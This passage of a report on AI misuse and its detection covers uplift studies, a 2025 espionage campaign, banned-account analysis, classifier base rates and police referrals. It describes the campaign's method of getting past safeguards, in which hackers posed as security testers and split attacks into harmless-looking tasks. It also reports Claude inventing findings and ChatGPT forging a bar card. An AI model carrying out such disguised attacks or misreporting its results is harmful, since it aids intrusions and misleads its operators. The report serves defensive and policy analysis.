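Sexual images are the strongest challenge to this conclusion. Faked nude photographs are also much older than generative AI, and someone skilled with editing software could make a convincing one before 2022. An undressing app saved that person an afternoon's work. But the 15 minors convicted in Almendralejo probably couldn't have made such pictures without one. Some of them might have learned to use editing software, but it is unlikely that many would have.

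The same tool can therefore give one person almost no uplift and another nearly all of their ability. AI made the method easier, but that description understates the effect on victims. A skilled forger was never likely to target a 14-year-old girl in a small Spanish town, but her classmates were. Once a harmful act becomes easy enough, people who would never have committed it before do so, and the number of offenders can matter more than how much ability each of them gained.

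Image abuse also takes less work than most hacking once the AI has finished. The boys only had to share the picture with a WhatsApp group, while a hacker with a working program still had to carry out the rest of the attack. AI helped beginners most when its output was all they needed to do harm.

### Experiments on biological weapons

Dario Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that AI might make biological weapons easier to produce. The catalogues of that year's misuse contain experiments, but no documented attempt to make such a weapon with a chatbot's help.

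The best-known test took place in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) describe how students without scientific training tested whether chatbots would help non-experts cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens, explained in general terms how to produce such viruses in a laboratory, and recommended that anyone without the skills hire someone to do it. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

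The result shows only that the chatbots' safeguards were poor and that the models could gather scattered information quickly. The abstract doesn't mention a comparison group of students with only a search engine, so the experiment can't show how much the students would have found without the chatbots. Nobody tested whether the students could have carried out the advice, and laboratory work depends heavily on practical skill that is hard to learn from text.

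*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), published in January 2024, did include the comparison. Teams planned a biological attack as if they were attackers, some with a language model and others with only the internet. Members could spend up to 80 hours each over seven weeks. According to RAND, the American research organisation that published the study, the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. This is much better evidence about uplift than the classroom hour, though it concerns plans on paper and models that are long out of date.

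Newer models give novices more help, at least with computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices without them. The tasks were done on a computer ("in silico"), so the study didn't directly test whether the same people could grow a virus. But it does show that the RAND result can't be relied on to describe current models.

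### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The conclusion that AI only assisted hackers held until the autumn of 2025. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

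The hackers had written software that controlled many copies of Claude Code. A person entered the name of a target, and the software divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing its clients' defences. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. People had to approve the most important steps, such as exploiting a weakness or deciding what data to take.

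Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. In 2023, by contrast, state hackers asked chatbots for advice and carried out the attacks themselves.

The percentage leaves out a good deal of human work. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had built the control software and that this was the hardest part. Claude's reports also contained exaggerated and sometimes invented findings, such as passwords that didn't work and public information presented as a discovery. The hackers had to check these results, which used up some of the time they had saved.

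Klein estimated that the operation would have taken a team of about ten without AI. Such estimates are rare, though this one is a company's estimate rather than a measurement. It also covers only the labour saved, not whether AI made new kinds of attack possible. A government that wants to spy on 30 organisations can employ ten hackers, so AI may have saved the group time and money without letting it do anything it couldn't already do. The same saving would matter far more to a criminal working alone.

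Several security specialists thought Anthropic had oversold the case. Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that defenders could look for. Klein replied that the company had shared these privately. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement "a marketing stunt". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools.

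Anthropic and Beaumont agree that the toolkit consisted overwhelmingly of freely available programs, but they disagree about how much that matters. Tim Mitchell of the security company Sophos offered the most useful reading in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He took the report to imply that an agent had replaced the person who would normally operate the tools, so defenders faced nothing new but had much less time to notice it. On that reading, AI added mainly speed and scale, with little gain in depth. Easterly's objection still stands, because the evidence is in logs that only Anthropic can read.

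### A study of 832 banned accounts

Judging whether attackers in general were getting more out of AI takes more than one case. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, tried to find out by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE's public list of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a three-part risk score from 0 to 100.

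| Part of the score | Points | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's bad intent was, their technical skill, known links to attackers, and their efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help with the harm requested, and how easily the product lets a user automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | The actual or possible consequences of the AI's help |

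Traditional formulas for the risk of a cyberattack multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, but Guru and colleagues add them. For example, an account whose owner has written working malware but has no known victim might score 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Multiplying these gives zero, while adding them gives 60, which better reflects how closely a defender should watch the account. The drawback is that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

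The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most users still wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. During the year, attackers made more use of AI to look up accounts inside networks they had already entered, and less use of it for phishing.

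The most surprising result is that users' technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of their risk score, which means that differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues infer that an attacker's skill is a weak guide to how much AI adds to what they can do. The riskiest users stood out because they had Claude work inside victims' systems.

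The true relationship may be stronger than that correlation. Claude graded each user's skill from their requests and their use of tools, but an expert in a hurry may ask a simple question, and a beginner may paste in instructions that an expert wrote. Random grading mistakes push a correlation towards zero. The choice of accounts may also have weakened the correlation. The researchers included only banned accounts about which they had enough detail, so a clumsy user who did nothing serious was less likely to be included.

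The rise from 33% to 56% is also uncertain. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to it. If Anthropic became better at recognising live break-ins during the year, the share of high-risk accounts would have grown even if attackers' behaviour had stayed the same. They point out that users' requests also changed, which suggests a real shift in behaviour, but a change in what a company detects can produce the same pattern.

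Most importantly, the score doesn't strictly measure uplift, because it reflects how much the model could help without accounting for what the user could have done alone. An experienced hacker who used Claude for work he had done by hand for ten years could score as high as someone who had never broken into anything.

The telecommunications company Verizon used 11 months of the same data in its annual report on data breaches. Fewer than 2.5% of attackers' AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", as CGTN (2026) reported, but warned that rapid progress might already have made this conclusion obsolete. Because the accounts came from Anthropic, Verizon's conclusion doesn't independently confirm the evidence.

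### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

In September 2026, Anthropic argued that AI had removed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state hackers and people working alone, so investigators could no longer infer from a skilful attack that a government was behind it.

Its strongest example is a French-speaking political activist who attacked European parties, news organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from one of them, including people's political opinions. The activist also used Claude to help build a search engine that let anyone look up people connected with a political movement by name. In another case, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login credentials belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours,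 with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

AI gave attackers much more technical depth between 2023 and 2026, including help with finding unknown flaws, which used to be a job for specialists. When Lin and colleagues asked criminal chatbots in 2023 for programs to exploit two already public flaws, none of the 50 they received worked. In 2026, a group in the Chinese province of Hunan had Claude examine network equipment around the clock, and in one month it produced more than a dozen possible flaws that nobody had reported before. Some of the group's other discoveries worked in its own test laboratory. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the hacking cases as "cheaper attacks, not new ones", which fits most of 2023 but misses this gain in depth. Anthropic partly agrees with that summary, since it found no operation that depended on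 an entirely novel technique.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the members of this group as two Chinese undergraduates. They were hardly novices, since they were studying computing and communications, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates also ran fairly elaborate operations. These cases are good evidence that one or two capable people can now do what used to take a team, but weaker evidence that someone with no skill can do the same.

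The best evidence for that stronger claim comes from Anthropic's report of August 2025. A seller in Britain offered ransomware kits on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Judging by his requests, he couldn't write the encryption or fix faults in the program without Claude, though Anthropic called the product capable. North Korean workers in fraudulent remote jobs seemed equally dependent, and asked for help with basic programming and with understanding a colleague's joke or emoji. A long series of elementary questions probably reflects real need, although people sometimes ask for help with things they could do alone.

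By contrast, the beginners whom Hughes and colleagues observed on criminal forums in 2026 got little out of Claude. Both findings can be true because the seller kept working on one product for months, while many forum members gave up after a few failed attempts. Attackers seem to need much less technical knowledge when they use AI, but they still need persistence.

Anthropic also described its cases as the "most notable and novel" it had found, rather than typical ones. They show what some attackers achieved, but not how many others tried and failed. They also don't show the most that attackers could do with AI, because none of the hackers used the company's most capable models. More automation didn't always mean more damage, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

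### The biological cases of 2026

The September report also describes five cases of possible biological misuse, the first that an AI company has made public, as far as Anthropic knows. All five involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant to cause harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

In May 2026 someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. The project involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests. The company investigated further because the scientists planned to do the work at a military research institute.

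Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Only Anthropic's weaker models answered, and the company judged that they added only a limited amount to what the researcher could do, since they mainly helped with data analysis, study design and writing. In a third case, the more capable Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The last two cases concerned research on venoms and toxins that could lead to painkillers or poisons.

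In 2023, people feared that a chatbot could give an untrained person an expert's abilities, and Soice and colleagues asked whether it could. The scientists in the 2026 cases already had training and, in some cases, access to specialised laboratories. Claude could save them time, perhaps weeks on a grant application, but they could have done much of the work without it. An expert may gain less than a novice in relative terms and still be more dangerous, because an expert can act on the advice.

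Anthropic reads the cases as evidence that scientists linked to hostile states use its models despite its restrictions, often knowing that the work could be used for both good and harm. It says the cases do not show that biological threats helped by Claude are imminent. It searched 30 days of activity connected with such states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

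Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who had reviewed the report before publication, drew a firmer conclusion. He called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. That goes beyond the evidence. Klein told Volz that Anthropic did not know whether anyone had meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

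*AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are, and quotes an X user who complained that journalists were repeating claims nobody could verify. Anthropic had a reasonable motive for leaving out the names, since publishing them could endanger scientists who had done nothing wrong. But the complaint about verification is fair, because without the names outsiders can't check whether the institute was military or whether the research was routine, and they have to take the company's estimate of the uplift on trust.

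## How do AI developers find and stop misuse?

Most of what outsiders know about how attackers use Claude and ChatGPT comes from the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI run to catch them. These systems cover only hosted models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides its investigators' work into six steps: detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, attributing it to someone where the evidence allows, banning the accounts, strengthening the safeguards and sharing what they learn. Software does most of the sorting before an investigator gets involved.

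### One account from sign-up to ban

Suppose a man opens a ChatGPT account to run a fake law firm that promises to recover fraud victims' lost money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the requests that real fraudsters, very likely in Cambodia, made to ChatGPT for this kind of scam. The man in this example makes the same requests.

Users agree to a usage policy when they sign up. OpenAI's policy of March 2023 already prohibited fraud and the creation of malware. In OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), prohibited uses range from harassment to weapons development and include attempts to bypass the safeguards. Fraudsters will ignore the policy, but it lets the company close their accounts without proving a crime. Developers write these rules themselves, and not always to prevent harm. In 2022 David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, defended a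 ban on pictures of China's leader by writing that political satire in China was "pretty not-okay". He cared more about people in China being able to use the tool than about satire, according to BGR's *AI Image Generator Midjourney Ends Free Trials*.

The man first asks for a letter to a victim, written in American English in the style of a lawyer. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content. But this letter looks harmless, so a 2023 model would have written it, and a 2026 model probably would too. The real group mostly wanted translations of messages to and from its victims. Because a single message may seem harmless, OpenAI now also trains ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up over a long conversation or across several.

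Next he asks for a membership card from the New York State Bar Association. A classifier might help here. It is a program that sorts text or images into categories such as allowed and suspect, and it can check both requests and answers. In early 2023 OpenAI used classifiers based on machine learning and on fixed rules. Its free version for outside programmers covered hate, self-harm, sex and violence, but had no category for fraud. By 2026 OpenAI was also using blocklists, software that compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material, and reasoning models that assess suspicious content. Even so, ChatGPT made a fake bar association card for the real fraudsters.

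Some classifiers block an answer at once, while others only flag the conversation for review. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic's most capable models now block prohibited hacking requests in real time, including those to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Anthropic also uses probes, which look for signs of misuse in the model's internal calculations rather than in its words.

If software flags the man's request for the card, the company must have kept a record of it for a person to review. In 2023 OpenAI kept requests that programmers sent to its models for 30 days to check for abuse. From April that year, ChatGPT users could turn off their chat history, but OpenAI still kept their conversations for 30 days for the same purpose. OpenAI says that by 2026 trained reviewers were assessing flagged conversations on secure systems, under confidentiality rules and with limited access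 to users' information.

The reviewer then looks at the rest of the account. OpenAI's reviewers now consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The man's account would look much worse as a whole than any one of his letters, because it would contain correspondence from several law firms, all asking for a fee in cryptocurrency, and confidentiality agreements that discourage victims from seeking other help. In 2023 OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban a customer who repeatedly broke the rules.

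Investigators can also look outside the account. In one case, OpenAI found websites and advertisements for at least six supposed law firms. It found no evidence that the firms were licensed, and some of their street addresses did not seem to exist. By February 2024, OpenAI was using its own models to pursue such leads and analyse how attackers used its services.

Finding out who is behind an account is hard. A few scam workers in Cambodia revealed themselves by giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. In another case, users posed as a consultancy in Hong Kong but wrote in the simplified characters of mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours. Clues like these are better evidence of where someone works than of who employs them. To identify the state hackers it banned in February 2024, OpenAI relied on what Microsoft already knew about the groups.

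OpenAI then closes the man's account, bans any others it can connect to him and tries to stop him from opening new ones. He can appeal. A ban removes his access to one company's models, but it may not end the fraud. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The same reports mentioned Chinese models running on the operators' own computers.

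The company may also warn others. Anthropic shares technical traces of attacks with governments and other companies. OpenAI has published regular reports since 2024, and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI laboratory to do so. Finally, the company uses the case to improve its safeguards. After studying 832 banned accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers and probes to look for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous users.

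### Why most alarms are false

Misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million conversations are malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 900 malicious conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. If a second, slower check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, 810 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones remain.

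| Stage | Malicious conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Left after the second check | 810 | About 1,000 | 45% |

After the first stage, more than 99% of the flags are wrong. If one reviewer spent ten minutes on each flag, the work would take about 16,800 hours, or more than eight years full-time. The second check reduces this to about 300 hours but misses another 90 malicious conversations, bringing the total missed to 190 of the original 1,000. The improvement also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both mistake crime fiction for crime, the second will remove few of those false alarms.

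Developers seldom publish the error rates of their classifiers. Anthropic did so in January 2025 for a system that blocks help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In its tests, the system cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic did not consider statistically significant. If the true increase were that large, the system would wrongly block 380,000 more conversations in every 100 million harmless ones.

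Developers can identify misuse more accurately by looking at whole accounts than at single conversations. Suppose the 1,000 malicious conversations came from 50 accounts and the harmless ones from about five million, with 20 conversations per account. If the company investigates only accounts with at least three flags, it will find practically all of the 50, because the classifier flags about 18 conversations in each. If false alarms were random, only about six innocent accounts would reach three flags.

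But a novelist or a security tester may set off the same classifier every day. Because false alarms aren't random, a real list would contain many more innocent people. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, also mentioned researchers who invent credible threats to see how a chatbot responds (The Star, *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, 2026). The rule would also miss anyone who did harm with one or two answers.

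A tip can lead investigators to an account that a classifier would miss. If a victim of the fake law firm reports its website to the police, and the police tell OpenAI, the company's investigators start with evidence of a crime and only have to find out which customer produced the text. Anthropic's investigators take leads from outside partners and public sources as well as from their own software. But tips reveal only the misuse that someone outside the company has noticed, so companies need classifiers too.

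### ElevenLabs and Midjourney

Two young companies had to improve their safeguards publicly in early 2023. ElevenLabs released a trial version of its voice-cloning service in January. Fortune (2023) reported that within weeks people were sharing clips in which Bill Gates seemed to say that a Covid vaccine caused AIDS and the actress Emma Watson seemed to read from *Mein Kampf*.

ElevenLabs said it was seeing increasing misuse and asked the public for advice. International Business Times quoted three remedies the company was considering: requiring payment details or proof of identity, making customers prove their right to a voice by submitting a sample of a set text, or withdrawing the cloning tool and checking each request by hand. The second most directly addressed the problem of customers cloning people's voices without their consent.

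On 1 February 2023, ElevenLabs announced that free users could no longer create custom voices, according to an update to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). It also promised a tool to detect audio made with its software, and said it was banning accounts. Payment makes a customer easier to trace, but it doesn't show that the person whose voice they upload has consented. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. The magician who made the recording told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs.

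Midjourney stopped offering free trials in late March 2023, soon after fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and of the Pope in a white puffer jacket spread widely. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, blamed "extraordinary demand and trial abuse" in a Discord message that Gizmodo reproduced. According to BGR, he added that new safeguards against abuse had not seemed sufficient. Many people took the decision to end free trials as a response to the fake pictures.

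Holz then said that Midjourney had to stop its free trials because so many people were opening throwaway accounts to get free pictures, according to The Business Standard's *Midjourney ends free trials due to ‘extraordinary abuse’*. By "abuse", he apparently meant people avoiding the $10 subscription. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Midjourney was acting against deepfakes. Ending the trials did make its users somewhat easier to identify, but a paying customer could still make a picture of a politician being arrested.

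### How long should companies keep conversations?

Reviewing a whole account requires a record of what its owner did weeks or months earlier. Records also let a company reconstruct an attack afterward. On New Year's Day 2025 a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, killed himself in a vehicle full of fuel and fireworks outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the explosion injured seven people. The Star reported that after police identified him, an OpenAI investigator looked for his conversations and found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives five days before the explosion.

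Longer storage helps investigators but exposes more innocent people's conversations to leaks, snooping by employees and court orders. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied until September and included conversations that users had deleted themselves, though almost none of those users had any connection with the case.

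One compromise is to keep suspicious conversations longer than others. Anthropic's rules in 2025 allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. If most flags are false, though, most of the people whose conversations it keeps longer will have done nothing wrong.

The police also want these records. OpenAI's policy is to give governments user data only in response to a valid legal demand, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). The table combines figures from OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 with later figures from its *Trust & transparency* page. "Content" means what users typed and the model's responses, and "non-content" means other account information.

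| Type of government request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Requests for content almost doubled, and the other two types nearly tripled. The numbers are tiny for a service that had 800 million weekly users by late 2025. The increases suggest that police are learning to ask for chatbot records, but they don't show whether crimes involving chatbots increased at the same rate.

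Many users did not realise that employees might read their conversations. In 2025 OpenAI explained in a long post about mental health that a small team reviewed the conversations of people who seemed to be planning to harm others, and might refer an imminent threat to the police. Al-Sibai described anger from people who regarded this as surveillance. Some of them might also object if a company ignored a threat against them, but their anger shows that a monitoring system can lose users' trust even if it works as designed.

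### Verified access for security specialists and biologists

Some requests are dangerous from one person and useful from another. A company's security team may ask how an attacker could exploit a flaw to find out whether its own computers are vulnerable, and a criminal may ask the same question. Answering both helps the criminal, but refusing both makes defenders' work harder.

Developers have responded by checking users' identities. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations. In April it added more levels of access and a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that refuses fewer security requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that the model can analyse a program for weaknesses or malicious functions without its source code.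 OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In May it began a limited preview of a stronger model, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, lets defenders continue work that its safeguards might otherwise block.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use their most sensitive abilities. The weakness is that a verified user may still intend harm. One of the two undergraduates in Hunan who used Claude to look for unknown flaws had worked at a security company, so a check of professional experience might have counted in his favour. OpenAI therefore monitors verified users too. Knowing users' real names also makes it easier to hold them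 responsible for misuse, which should deter some people who have a career to lose.

Identity checks may be less useful in biology. In August 2025 OpenAI announced a programme that gives vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of GPT-5. Such programmes can keep out an untrained person who wants to make a pathogen. But the five possible cases of biological misuse that Anthropic described in September 2026 all involved working scientists, so requiring users to prove their profession would not have excluded any of them. A reviewer would also have to judge the institute and the experiment, which takes scientific expertise and may still leave the purpose unclear.

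### When should a developer tell the police?

In the article that The Star republished, legal experts told the *New York Times* that American law generally stops technology companies from passing private conversations to the police without a judge's permission. Exceptions cover child abuse images, which companies must report, and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, where the company has to decide whether the danger is real.

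After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, which alerts staff when a user's conversations seem to be growing more threatening. In June 2025, the company's monitoring flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, who had been discussing gun violence with ChatGPT. Human reviewers considered telling the police, but they found no credible and imminent plan, which was the company's threshold for doing so, and banned the account instead.

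On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, at home and at a local school, and then killed herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The classifier and human reviewers had identified a dangerous user in June, but OpenAI failed by deciding not to call the police and by not enforcing the ban on her second account.

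O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February that the company had relaxed its referral criteria some months earlier. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would consider a referral, and experts in mental health and behaviour now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds for automated alerts.

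This admission is important, but it doesn't show how many harmless people OpenAI would also have reported under the new criteria. OpenAI could find out by applying the criteria to old cases. Solomon asked for something close to this, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). He wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the Canadian police should have it.

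OpenAI had typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a digest of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Some employees wanted to report more, while the legal team stressed users' privacy. A hundred times as many referrals would still involve only a tiny fraction of users, but each could bring armed police to the home of someone who had been writing a story.

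Marple thinks the police, rather than a company's employees, should decide which threats are credible. He wants a law that makes chatbot companies report suspicious activity, much as banks report suspicious payments. Sean Zadig, the head of information security at Yahoo, agrees that companies have an ethical duty to act, but opposes a legal one. He argues that if the government required companies to search for threats, courts might treat the companies as government agents and their searches as unconstitutional. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warns that the police could receive more reports than they can use.

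The base rate supports German's concern, since most reports would be false alarms if companies had to report every flag. The base rate is a weaker objection to reporting cases that have passed human review, as Van Rootselaar's had. An experienced reviewer can check where a user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to act. The police can also check things a company can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or whether officers already know the household.

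In August 2026, a referral did lead to the arrest of a man in Florida. He had repeatedly described to ChatGPT a detailed plan to murder his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). The OECD's automated summary concludes that this plausibly prevented harm, but nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan. The same uncertainty makes successful referrals in general harder to identify than missed ones that end in tragedy.

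Victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and their families have sued OpenAI for negligence in California. In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Days later, the province also sued in California. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but the premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

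The Canadian government's proposed Bill C-34 would make such decisions more visible. Companies would have to publish safety plans that describe any procedure they have for reporting serious risks to the police, and disclose how often they make such reports, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The bill was still before Parliament in October, when the justice minister tabled an assessment of its effect on constitutional rights (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the disclosure rule will encourage companies to report sensitive conversations, which the police might otherwise need a judge's permission to read. That is possible, because a company that publishes a low number may look negligent after the next attack. But without published numbers, nobody outside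 the company can tell whether it reports too little or too much.

### How far can outsiders check what developers report?

Some of the figures that developers publish can be checked against outside records. OpenAI sent 126,597 child abuse reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, and NCMEC can compare that number with its own records. OpenAI also publishes moderation figures under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but only for users in member states. Its *Trust & transparency* page does not include the number of cases it refers to the police on its own initiative, the central figure in the Tumbler Ridge dispute.

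Outsiders can confirm parts of some investigations. The FBI and at least one of the law firms that the fraudsters impersonated issued public warnings about the fake recovery service. These warnings show that the fraud existed, but not how much of its text ChatGPT wrote. Influence operations are easier to check, because researchers can compare a quoted post with the public account that published it.

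Private fraud leaves much less for outsiders to examine. OpenAI described a group that used a chatbot and human workers to lure Indonesian men into a fake dating service. The criminals' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI said it could not verify these claims because it could see what the criminals told ChatGPT but not their bank accounts.

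Outsiders also can't examine the misuse that a company failed to detect, and the company can't examine it directly either. It could estimate how much it missed by having people review a random sample of unflagged conversations, but misuse is so rare that the sample would have to be enormous. In the invented example, 100 of the 99.9 million unflagged conversations were malicious, or about one in a million. Readers therefore can't tell from a published total of banned accounts how much misuse took place or what share of it the company caught.

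Companies also have reasons to be selective about what they disclose, since a successful investigation is good publicity and a failure may become evidence in a lawsuit. Marple said that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that might reflect badly on its product, because a report to the police can also reveal what the chatbot contributed. OpenAI said instead that it was cautious because a police interrogation can be very distressing for someone who turns out to be harmless. A company can have both motives at once, and both favour not reporting a user to the police.

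The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may provide an unusually direct check. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that OpenAI refused to share Van Rootselaar's conversations with the provincial government. OpenAI then asked the court to keep them sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected most of that request on 3 December 2026, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy. OpenAI had also failed to show that the American law protecting electronic communications applies to ChatGPT.

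The magazine *Mother Jones* had already reported, partly from unnamed sources, that the chatbot praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and suggested improvements. If that is accurate, the case involves the chatbot's failure to refuse as it was trained to, as well as OpenAI's decision about whether to alert the police. Corley ordered the release of the conversations on 8 December, except for those about weapons and explosives. Readers will then be able to judge whether it was reasonable for OpenAI's reviewers to conclude in June 2025 that there was no credible and imminent plan.

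## What can platforms and other intermediaries do once the content or the model is out?

A developer's monitoring ends when a user saves a picture or runs a downloaded model at home. But most harmful material still has to pass through other companies, such as social networks, app stores, web hosts and banks, to reach a victim. These intermediaries seldom know how someone made a file, but some of their methods work without that information.

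### Removing networks of fake accounts

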